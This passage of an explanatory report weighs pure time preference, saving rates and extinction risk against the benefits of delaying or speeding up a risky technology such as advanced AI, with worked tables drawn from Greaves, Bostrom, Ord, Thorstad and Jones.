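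Another response is that the future isn't endless, because humanity will eventually die out. Some authors whom Greaves discusses think it perverse to base ethics for the actual world on paradoxes about infinity. With a fixed end date, we can treat every year equally, respect the Pareto principle and rank all outcomes by their totals, but the ranking then depends on an end date that nobody knows.

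Assuming a small yearly risk of extinction, such as Stern's 0.1%, removes the need for an end date. Every year counts fully if anyone lives to see it, and the expected total stays finite. This works only if the risk doesn't fall too fast. If humanity became safe enough to have a real chance of surviving for ever, the expected total could be infinite again.

Some economists use the infinity problems to argue for positive pure time preference. Greaves reports a good reply from Dasgupta, that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough. Nothing in the theorems counts against a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, and over ten years nobody could tell that rate from zero. The theorems are therefore a reason to be careful with infinite sums, but not a reason to discount the next decade at 1.5% or 3%.

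### How much a patient society would save

A simple model shows how equal weight can lead to saving rates as high as the two thirds of income that troubled Arrow. Suppose all income is a return on wealth, at a constant rate i. Under the best plan, society can't gain by moving a pound of spending from one year to the next. A pound saved grows at rate i, while the value of an extra pound falls at rate δ + ηg, so the two rates must be equal. Consumption should therefore grow at

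g = (i − δ)/η

A society that saves a share s of its income adds s × i to each pound of wealth every year, so wealth and consumption both grow at s × i. Setting this equal to g gives

s = (i − δ)/(η × i)

If δ is zero, the return cancels out and the saving rate is 1/η. The table shows the rates when wealth earns 5% a year.

| Pure time preference (δ) | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
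| 0% | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 65% | 49% | 33% |
| 1.5% | 70% | 47% | 35% | 23% |
| 3% | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |

In the top left corner of the table, society would save everything and never spend, so there is no best plan. In the second row, a time preference rate of 0.1% is enough to make endless sums finite, but it barely reduces saving. Bringing saving down to normal levels requires a rate of several percent or a higher η.

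Some economists, including Dasgupta, conclude from such figures that η must be higher than Arrow assumed. Greaves points out that in the standard model η also measures aversion to risk and to inequality between people alive at the same time. At η = 3, an extra pound does eight times as much good for one person as for someone twice as rich. It would be right to take £8 from the richer person even if only a little over £1 reached the poorer one. Few people who want saving to fall to a third of income would also accept that, so some economists use separate parameters instead of a single η.

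The high saving rates also depend on the table's assumptions that growth comes only from saving and that the return on wealth does not fall as wealth accumulates. If technology instead improves steadily regardless of saving, and extra capital brings diminishing returns, the long-run saving rate at zero δ in the standard growth model is α/η, ignoring wear and tear. Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With α at one third and η at 1.5, society saves 22% of its income. That is a bearable burden, so Arrow's objection is much weaker when technology improves steadily.

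Where the high rates do apply, the objection to them is stronger than the usual objection that utilitarianism is too demanding. Greaves notes that utilitarianism usually requires the rich to give to the poor, whereas here people would give up most of their income for successors who are already richer than they are.

### The benefit that is always better later

In a 1965 paper on economic growth, Koopmans described a stranger problem. Suppose society makes a sacrifice now and can enjoy the proceeds whenever it likes. If the population keeps growing and everyone counts, waiting longer always increases total wellbeing because more people will be there to enjoy the proceeds, so there is no best date to stop waiting. He later called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

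He found that when each generation's average wellbeing counts once, whatever the generation's size, a best plan exists at a discount rate of zero but not at any lower rate. If each person counts equally instead, and the population grows by 1% a year, the effect is the same as discounting those averages at minus 1%. Pure time preference would then have to be at least 1% for a best plan to exist.

At the meeting where Koopmans presented the paper, a discussant argued that if time has no beginning as well as no end, positive rates fail too, leaving only zero (*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*). The discussant accepted the mathematics but refused to conclude that people have no choice about how patient to be.

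Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that utilitarians who don't discount would save forever. Never spending means the splurge never happens, which is worse than spending on any date, and a utilitarian can see that in advance. Rendall thinks the real difficulty is that nobody can foresee the end of the world. Still, someone who decides one year at a time, and waits whenever waiting another year would be better, ends up with nothing.

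The same thing can happen with a risky technology. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of failing and losing the whole benefit, and each year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining risk. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a published study. The value of launching after t years, as a share of a certain success today, is

exp(−ρt) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))

Here p₀ is the starting risk of 20%, and r is the speed at which the risk falls rather than a discount rate. A fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105. Waiting a little longer reduces the remaining risk p at a rate of r × p, and it costs ρ × (1 − p) through discounting. The gain and the cost are equal when

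p = ρ/(ρ + r)

That is the best moment to launch. If the starting risk is already lower than this, we should launch at once.

| ρ per year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Value at the best date | Value after exactly ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | For ever | Approaches zero | Approaches 1, never reached | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1.5% | 4.5 years | 12.5% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
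| 3% | None | 20% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Launching now is worth 0.80 in every row, so a ten-year wait is clearly better when ρ is 0.1%, clearly worse when it is 3%, and almost no different when it is 1.5%. Ten years is the best wait when ρ is about 0.8%.

With ρ at zero, waiting another year is always better. After 50 years the remaining risk is about 0.1%, and one more year still cuts it by 0.01 percentage points, while the delay doesn't lower the benefit's total value. Someone who keeps waiting for this reason never launches and gets nothing, when even a launch on the first day was worth 0.80. Dasgupta's tiny rate technically solves this, but at 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year the best wait is about 2,200 years. An end date helps more. If the benefit could run for 1,000 years from today and we count all those years equally, the best wait is again about 29 years, and even with a billion years it is only about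 160.

The answers also depend on how fast waiting reduces the risk. Slower progress on safety makes patient people wait longer but gives impatient people less reason to wait. If the risk fell by only 5% a year, someone with ρ at 0.1% would wait about 46 years instead of 29, and someone with ρ at 1.5% would launch immediately.

The model assigns no value to life before the technology arrives. Bostrom's 2026 timing models include that value, which makes waiting more attractive when a failed launch would kill everyone.

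### Plans that change as the date approaches

People may choose the best date and then not keep to it. With a constant ρ, a planner who sets out to wait 4.5 years and reviews the decision after two will still want to wait another 2.5. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if people discount a benefit according to how far away it is, only a constant rate guarantees that they will stick to their plans when nothing else has changed.

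The reason is that a choice between two future dates depends on the ratio of their weights. At a constant rate, that ratio depends only on the gap between the dates, so it stays the same as the dates approach. If the rate is higher for the near future, as many experiments on individuals suggest, the ratio changes as the earlier date approaches. This happened to the government that planned to wait until 2056 and then launched in 2046. Strotz considered two remedies. People can bind themselves in advance, or choose only plans they expect their later selves to carry out.

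A constant discount rate can still lead to regret. Suppose a health service discounts future lives at 3% a year but gives past and present lives equal weight. In 2026 it can save 100 people now or 120 people in 2036. It saves the 100 because, after discounting, the 120 count as only 89. In 2036 it gives both groups equal weight and wishes it had waited. Greaves thinks this kind of foreseeable regret is arguably less bad than foreseeable backtracking, in which people adopt a plan they know they will later try to reverse.

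Groups can backtrack even if none of their members would. Suppose that each member discounts at a constant rate but the rates differ, and that the group follows its members whenever they all agree. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that if such a group always applies the same method, looking ahead from the present, its choices will be inconsistent over time unless one member decides everything.

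To see why, suppose half the members of a group discount at 1% a year and the other half at 10%, and the group averages the weights they give to each future date. The group will accept a ten-year delay starting today only if waiting increases the benefit by at least 57%. For a ten-year delay starting in 30 years, an increase of 15% is enough, because the impatient members care so little about anything that far away that the patient members effectively decide. So in 2026 the group might plan to hold a technology back from 2056 to 2066 to make it 30% more valuable. In 2056, the impatient members care about the outcome again, and the same group votes to launch because 30% is less than the 57% it now requires.

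The group could avoid this by keeping the weights it used in 2026. But by 2056 the impatient half would have only about 6% of the total weight and would be living with a ten-year delay that almost none of them wanted.

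## How a decade compares with the whole future

If every year counts equally, how much a ten-year delay matters depends on how long people could go on enjoying the benefit. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a future in which our descendants settle the surrounding galaxies and live there for billions of years. He concluded that delaying this future would prevent an enormous number of lives from being lived, but that almost any gain in safety would be worth the delay.

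### Lives lost per second

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and the energy they release before people arrive is lost for good. Bostrom asked how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom mentions an earlier estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century of delay. That estimate depends on people being able to use all the wasted energy, which no known technology comes close to doing, so he counts stars instead. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ of them. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and Bostrom assumes that 10¹⁷ a second is enough to run a human mind. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second.

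Bostrom gives a second estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. A one-second delay then loses more than 10¹³ potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. He adds that only the huge size of these figures matters, not their exact values.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that caution matters more than haste, because a delay loses a small part of the future while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

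Suppose people could flourish at a steady level for a billion years. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds a 1% chance of getting all those years, an average gain of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions. Ten years is one hundred-millionth of a billion years, so a decade's delay is justified if it cuts the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

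The number of people per star does not affect this comparison, because doubling it doubles the loss from both a delay and a catastrophe. The quality of those lives does not affect it either, as long as they are good on balance. Bostrom calls that a weak assumption, but some critics reject it because people thrive only in particular conditions and new technology has often developed faster than our ability to manage it. If future lives were bad on balance, delay and extinction would both prevent harm, and the argument would reverse.

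Bostrom also says that his conclusion can survive some discounting, but this is true only if the discount rate is very low or falls towards zero. At a constant rate of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay loses about 1% of the value of even an endless future. That is a million times the share lost on Bostrom's scale, so a very slight gain in safety no longer justifies the delay.

### A break-even rule

The same comparison works for any horizon or discount rate. Let s₀ be the chance that a launch today succeeds, and s₁ the chance that a launch in ten years does. If a failure loses the whole benefit, waiting ten years pays when

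s₁/s₀ > exp(10ρ)

Without discounting, if the benefit could run until an end date H years from now, it pays when

s₁/s₀ > H/(H − 10)

Launching now gives a chance s₀ of H good years, and waiting ten years gives a chance s₁ of H − 10, so waiting gives more expected good years if s₁(H − 10) > s₀H. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes a similar comparison. In Ord's framework, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Under the inequality above, that gain outweighs a ten-year wait if H is more than 810 years.

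The table applies the rule to a launch that has an 80% chance of success today. The figures are this report's own calculations from illustrative inputs. In the last column, life before the technology arrives is worth half as much as life after it, and a failed launch ends the earlier life too.

| How the future counts | Success chance needed after ten years | The same, if life before arrival is worth half as much as life after |
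|---|---|---|
| A billion years, no discounting | 80.0000008% | 80.0000003% |
| 600 years, no discounting | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| 100 years, no discounting | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| ρ = 0.1% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| ρ = 1.5% | 92.9% | 84.9% |
| ρ = 3% | No improvement is enough | 90.5% |

Raising a launch's chance of success from 80% to 100% makes it only 1.25 times as valuable. If life before the technology arrives counts for nothing, then no improvement in those odds can justify a ten-year wait at discount rates above about 2.2% a year. If the chance of success is already 98%, there is less to gain and the limit falls to 0.2%.

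The last column differs so much because waiting people still have lives to enjoy. If life before arrival is worth a fraction w of life after, waiting pays when

s₁ − s₀ > (s₀ − w) × (exp(10ρ) − 1)

With w at 80%, the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement is enough to justify waiting, whatever the discount rate. If present life is better than that, people should wait even without an improvement, because a launch would risk a good life for a slightly better one.

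The rule adds up wellbeing year by year regardless of who receives it, so it leaves out what people lose by dying during the wait.

### Whether a delay also postpones the end

The rows without discounting assume that humanity ends on the same date whenever the launch happens. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, shows how much this assumption matters. He imagines all progress, including in science, the economy and moral norms, arriving a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which could be much higher.

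But progress might itself bring about the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its discovery. Then advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner, and people lose a year at today's quality and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

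If the end date is fixed, waiting ten years replaces ten years at the final quality of life with ten at today's. If the end date moves back by the same amount, waiting only adds ten years at today's quality. In the table's 100-year case, where present life is worth half as much as life with the technology, the success chance needed to justify waiting is 83.3%. If the benefit instead lasts 100 years whenever it starts, the required chance falls to 75%, so waiting could be worthwhile even if it made the launch more dangerous.

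Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He also gives a reason to think that advancing progress is still good on average. If the final years will be ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress by a year gains the equivalent of nine present-quality years if the end is fixed, and loses one if the end also comes a year earlier. A 10% chance of a fixed end is enough for the expected gain to equal the expected loss.

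Ord's argument concerns progress as a whole, whereas a planned delay usually holds back one technology while medicine and safety research continue. He is open to arguments for advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, which he calls differential progress. Whether such a delay moves the end date depends on the danger. Holding back an AI system postpones any catastrophe the system would cause, but not an asteroid impact.

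A delay also does harm if an asteroid strikes during the wait and the technology could have stopped it. Ord cites fossil evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, which is a limit of about 1 in 10,000 per decade. That limit is ten thousand times the share of the future lost in a ten-year delay, which is one hundred-millionth on Bostrom's scale. For someone who expects a billion-year future, the main harm from waiting could therefore be the chance that humanity dies out from another cause before the technology arrives.

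### How long humanity can expect to last

Estimates of human-made risk are much higher. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, counterintuitively, such a high risk often makes reducing it less valuable.

His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

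v × (1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century in both cases, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century of human life.

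If the risk stayed at 20% per century, it would act like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. To justify a ten-year wait, the chance of success would have to rise from 80% to 81.8%. That 1.8-percentage-point improvement is more than two million times what Bostrom's scale requires, but a delay that made the launch clearly safer would still meet that requirement.

Thorstad tests whether the result changes if future centuries are more valuable than this one. Suppose value grows with the square of the number of centuries, so that the tenth century is 100 times as valuable as this one and the twentieth is 400 times as valuable. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as this century if the risk is 20% per century, and 495 times as much if it is 2%. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but most of that gain is lost if the risk per century is high.

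Safety becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 times as much as the present century. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same cut is worth less than three times as much. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

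Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile AI or an engineered disease that could kill everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. Thorstad also finds little evidence that humanity will soon become much wiser, and he criticises growth models in which societies become safer by spending more on safety as they grow richer.

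He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the time of perils, but that possibility is hard to ignore when AI is the technology being delayed. If a successful launch would end a risk of 20% per century, waiting ten years carries a 2.2% chance that nobody survives to launch it. The success chance needed is 81.8%, the same as when the risk never ends.

Nobody knows how long the future will be, and a small chance of a very long one can dominate the average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that humanity has 600 years left and a 1% chance that it has a billion. The average is about 10 million years, so a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 80% to 80.00008%. Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest for people who are almost certain that risk will stay high, or who refuse to base the decision on a remote chance of an enormous future.

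### Galaxies moving out of reach

During a delay, more galaxies also pass out of reach, because the universe is expanding at an increasing rate. Astronomers measure the distance to these galaxies by redshift, which is how much expansion has stretched their light. According to *A Map of the Universe*, nothing we send today can ever reach a galaxy with a redshift above 1.69. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* puts the limit at 1.7 for a one-way rocket trip and 0.65 for a round trip.

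Our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, out of some 6 × 10²² in the observable universe. If stars are spread evenly, these counts imply that the signals can reach roughly 15 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. Because volume scales with the cube of distance, a year's delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable stars.

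A ten-year delay therefore loses about one part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies. In a billion-year future, that adds about a fifth to the loss from the lost time. The share of galaxies lost stays the same however long the future is, while the share of time lost shrinks. In a trillion-year future, ten years is only one part in a hundred billion, so the lost galaxies account for nearly all the loss. Even then, a delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would easily be worthwhile.

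### Better and worse ways to survive

Bostrom later turned his conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill et al., 2026) argues that the rule ignores differences between the futures in which humanity survives.

In one of their examples, governments can form a powerful world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also reduce diversity and make rule more authoritarian, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Under Maxipok, governments should form it. But if a future without it is worth 100 if humanity survives, accepting the 1% risk gives an expected value of 99, while forming the world government gives 95.

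Maxipok would be a good guide if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. One reason to expect this is that any reasonably good civilisation might keep improving until it came close to the ideal. MacAskill and co-authors reply that a dictator could learn what is good and not care. Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit, which a large and happy society would nearly reach. They find this intuitive but insufficient, partly because it may be wrong and partly because different groups may divide the future's resources and use them very differently.

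The break-even rule also covers the quality of the future, because making the future 5% more valuable does as much good as raising the chance of success from 80% to 84%. A ten-year wait could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't make the launch any safer. MacAskill and co-authors suggest delaying artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) to give people more time to deliberate. They think its arrival could make some decisions nearly permanent, such as who holds power and which rights digital minds have.

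A delay could also make those decisions worse. If enforcing it required institutions that made every later year 5% less valuable, the chance of success would have to rise from 80% to 84.2% to offset that loss, before counting the lost decade.

### If AI systems replaced humanity

Treating a catastrophe as the loss of all future value makes sense for an asteroid that destroys all complex life. An AI takeover might be different, because the AI systems would still exist and could build a civilisation of their own, with experiences and preferences that matter. A utilitarian who cares about wellbeing in any kind of creature has no reason to value that civilisation at zero. Some critics conclude that the usual case for delaying AI depends on attachment to the human species. They add that every human generation dies and leaves the world to others anyway.

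People who defend the delay reply that nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be nearly as valuable as a human one. The systems might not be conscious. Even if they were, they might care about very different things, whereas our descendants will share our genes and much of our culture. The critics answer that AI systems might also do better than people, and that their makers will have trained them on human writing.

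The objection has a large effect over short horizons. Suppose an AI civilisation would be worth half as much as a human one. A failed launch then loses only half the value, so launching today is worth 90% as much as a certain success, instead of 80%. With a 600-year horizon, the improvement in the chance of success needed to justify a ten-year wait rises from 1.4 to about 3 percentage points. At a discount rate of 1.5%, no improvement would justify the wait.

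Over a billion years, the same assumption raises the improvement needed from 0.0000008 to 0.0000018 percentage points, which hardly matters. The critics defeat Bostrom's argument only if AI successors would be worth as much as humans on average, or very nearly. Not knowing which would be better doesn't establish that. Any chance that AI systems would feel nothing lowers their expected value, unless an equally weighty chance of their doing better than humans offsets it.

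One thought experiment suggests that most people don't care much about the species as such. In it, everyone alive can have either a century of excellent life, after which they die peacefully and conscious aliens inherit the world, or two years of misery, after which new humans replace them. Many people would probably choose the century, but that option also gives everyone now alive a far better life. A fairer test would keep their lives the same and change only who comes next.

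If AI successors were as valuable as humans, the impersonal reason for a delay would largely disappear. The choice would then depend mostly on the interests of people alive today, who could die in a takeover, or of old age during a delay.

### Very small reductions in risk

Taken literally, Bostrom's figure suggests that humanity should accept a ten-million-year pause to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Some people doubt the argument for that reason alone. But even without discounting, a pause that long would not be worthwhile if people needed the new technology to protect themselves from natural disasters. At Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 natural existential risk per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the pause.

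Shorter delays test the argument better. If holding AI back for five years cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, that would be about 2,000 times the reduction needed to justify the delay on Bostrom's scale. Yet people would go without better medicine for five years in return for an effect too small to measure. Some critics would therefore discount the future slightly, because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach.

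Parfit's reply that an unreliable prediction should get a lower probability, whatever its date, applies here too. The weak point is the 0.001 figure, because someone who can't tell whether a delay would lower the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one has little basis for claiming an average benefit a thousand times smaller.

Even a slight discount rate would rule out delays that barely improve the chance of success, while still allowing those that improve it a lot. If the chance starts at 80%, any rate above about 0.00025% a year is enough to reject a five-year delay that adds 0.001 percentage points. If the delay added ten percentage points, it would be worthwhile at any rate below about 2.4% a year.

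## Economic models that weigh growth against extinction risk

The break-even rule takes a technology's benefit as given, but economists who study the same choice usually derive it from economic growth. In their models, a technology makes people richer but might kill everyone, and the richer people are, the less an extra pound is worth to them. The rate at which that value falls is called η, and it often affects the answer more than the discount rate does.

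### How much danger growth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models a planner who chooses how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. When she switches it off, growth stops and the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached for ever. For simplicity, the model treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once.

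To compare the growth with the danger, Jones expresses the value of a year of life in terms of consumption. A typical American figure is $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If v is that multiple, g is the growth rate and h is the yearly chance of extinction, the planner should keep the AI running as long as

h × v < g

At the start, v is 6, and 1% × 6 is 6%, less than the 10% gain in consumption, so she switches the AI on. As people grow richer, v rises because extra money matters less to them relative to staying alive, and she stops when v reaches 10.

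| η | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With η at 1, v rises by only 1 each time consumption multiplies by 2.7, so people have to become 55 times richer before v reaches 10 and she stops. With η at 2, consumption has to rise by just 57%.

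If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, because 2% × 6 is 12%. The risk would have to be below about 1.7% for the planner to switch it on. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and we can't determine from data which is closer to the truth. The model shows what the decision depends on, but we can't use it to decide whether to run a real AI.

The discount rate has no effect in this model. Survivors get the whole gain immediately and keep it forever, so a lower rate raises the values of the gain and the loss by the same proportion.

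The risk people would accept depends on their income, which a model with a single planner doesn't show. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption, so she would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times her yearly consumption and would accept less than 0.8%.

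### Curvature against the discount rate

In Jones's second model, growth and deaths happen over time, so the discount rate matters. The planner adopts AI either permanently or never. Adopting it raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Jones sets time preference, net of the birth rate, at 1% a year and adds a 1% yearly death rate, so the planner discounts future wellbeing at 2% a year.

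With η at 2, a year of life at today's average consumption is worth 6 units, and higher consumption can never raise that above 7. The discounted total is 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite wealth from the first day would raise the total only to 350 and the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

The table applies the same formula to other discount rates.

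| Total discount rate | Acceptable risk, η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2% (Jones) | 36% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.7% | 2.8% |

At Jones's discount rate, raising η from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 36% to 4.9%. With η at 2, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% increases the acceptable risk only from 3.5% to 5.7%. The discount rate has a large effect only when it is close to zero.

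Patience can raise or lower the extinction risk a planner will accept, depending on η. When η is 1, wellbeing keeps rising with wealth, so a patient planner accepts more risk for the sake of enormous wealth in the far future. When η is 2 or 3, wellbeing has a maximum, and ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it. AI mainly gets them there sooner, while extinction loses every later year, so a patient planner accepts less risk.

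Economists don't agree on η closely enough to settle how much risk is acceptable. The Treasury uses 1.0 in its discounting guidance, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics. In Jones's model, those two values give acceptable risks of 36% and 10%. Nobody has observed how people value money after a 55-fold rise in consumption. New goods may also raise the maximum wellbeing that money can buy. For example, no amount of money could buy an antibiotic a thousand years ago.

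Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion for AI that can do all economically valuable work. Their planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might refuse the technology if some risk remained. This result reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as wealth grows. The estimates of extinction risk they collect range from 0% to almost 100%. Forecasters on Metaculus attribute about 3 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI. If launching the technology carried that risk, Jones's planner would launch it with η at 2 but not with η at 3.

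Growiec and Prettner add that an AI could start out safe and become dangerous later, whereas Jones's second model assumes all the danger comes at launch. If η is 2, even an extra extinction risk of 0.1% a year after launch would use up nearly all of the 4.9% risk the planner was willing to accept.

### If the technology also lengthens lives

Richer people get less from each extra pound, but an extra year of life keeps its value. Jones therefore considers an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% with η at 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with η at 3. Most of this increase does not depend on growth, because the lower death rate cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. That makes a constant stream of wellbeing a third more valuable, which alone would justify a 25% risk.

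Greater patience raises the acceptable risk further. When Jones lowers time preference, net of births, to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for an AI that brings infinite wealth and longer lives rises above 90% for all three values of η. This seems to be the reverse of Bostrom's argument that people who care about the far future should put safety first. The acceptable risk is this high partly because births continue at the same rate while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. But Jones also gives an example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50% with no discounting.

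These high figures depend on the choice being now or never. If a safer launch in ten years would give people the same long lives, a very patient planner would lose little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and says his calculations apply from that point.

### What ten years costs in Jones's model

The second model can also price a delay. Suppose consumption keeps growing at 2% during the wait and the planner discounts at Jones's 2% in total. Delaying a perfectly safe launch by ten years then loses the following share of its value:

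| Case | Value lost |
|---|---|
| η = 1 | 6.6% |
| η = 2 | 1.6% |
| η = 3 | 0.8% |
| η = 2, with longer lives | 5.8% |

These losses are much smaller than the 18% that a 2% discount rate would remove if life before the launch counted for nothing.

If η is 2 and lifespans don't change, a planner facing a 4% extinction risk would choose launching over never launching, but she should wait if ten years of safety work could bring the risk below 2.9%. If the risk is already under 1.6%, no improvement in safety justifies a ten-year wait. If the technology also lengthens lives, ten years of safety work would have to reduce a 10% risk to about 5% to justify the wait.

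An online post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds pauses to Jones's first model. It assumes that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and that a six-month pause cuts that yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause helps only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. In the best case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

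The post also reports optimal pauses of 5 and 13 years in two cases, assuming that the risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. When η is low, a lower discount rate lengthens the optimal pause. According to a correction from August 2025, a coding error made some results in this table wrong, and new code finds pauses worthwhile in more cases. The 5- and 13-year figures are therefore weak evidence for any particular delay. A pause is also unlikely to make AI safer, according to the post, unless people invest in safety during it.

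### When faster growth makes people safer

Jones's planner faces no danger of extinction if she doesn't use AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead start from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. They assume that the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology. The total risk then depends on how dangerous each stage of technology is and how long it lasts, so moving through the stages faster reduces the total risk.

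In their illustration, today's risk is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year advance in all technology skips about 1.1% of cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, freezing all technology at today's level for ten years would lower that chance by about 0.6 percentage points.

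They also explain that the danger might eventually fall because a planner can give up some consumption to make technology safer, and becomes more willing to do so as people get richer. In their model, risk first rises because people are too poor to give up much, then falls as they spend more on safety. In their illustration, risk falls by 0.4% a year in the long run, while consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of the 2% that technology would allow.

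Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a discount rate of 2%. A lower rate makes the future more valuable and leads the planner to spend more on safety, as greater wealth also does. But at any positive discount rate, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1. Otherwise the risk falls too slowly or not at all, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The parameter values that link technology and spending to danger are assumptions, chosen partly to make the pattern easy to see on a graph.

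Faster growth doesn't always help. If the danger never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable however fast the economy grows, and with η below 1, faster growth can make it come sooner. Faster growth can also be harmful if safety improves at a rate that doesn't depend on growth. For example, if regulators won't know how to control a technology for another twenty years, getting it ten years earlier means ten more years without effective controls.

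The argument also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, developing the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one by one, speed can increase the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, acceleration reduces risk in more cases when safety policy is included.

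In an earlier version, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. According to a summary by Southan, Thorstad objected that this version treated consumption as the source of danger, when new technology is more plausible. The 2024 version ties danger directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it answers his objection.

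In a more recent version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology for ten years. Like Ord's argument about progress as a whole, it applies much less to delaying one dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that delaying particular technologies may reduce risk more than changing the overall pace.

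### How long to wait when waiting is also dangerous

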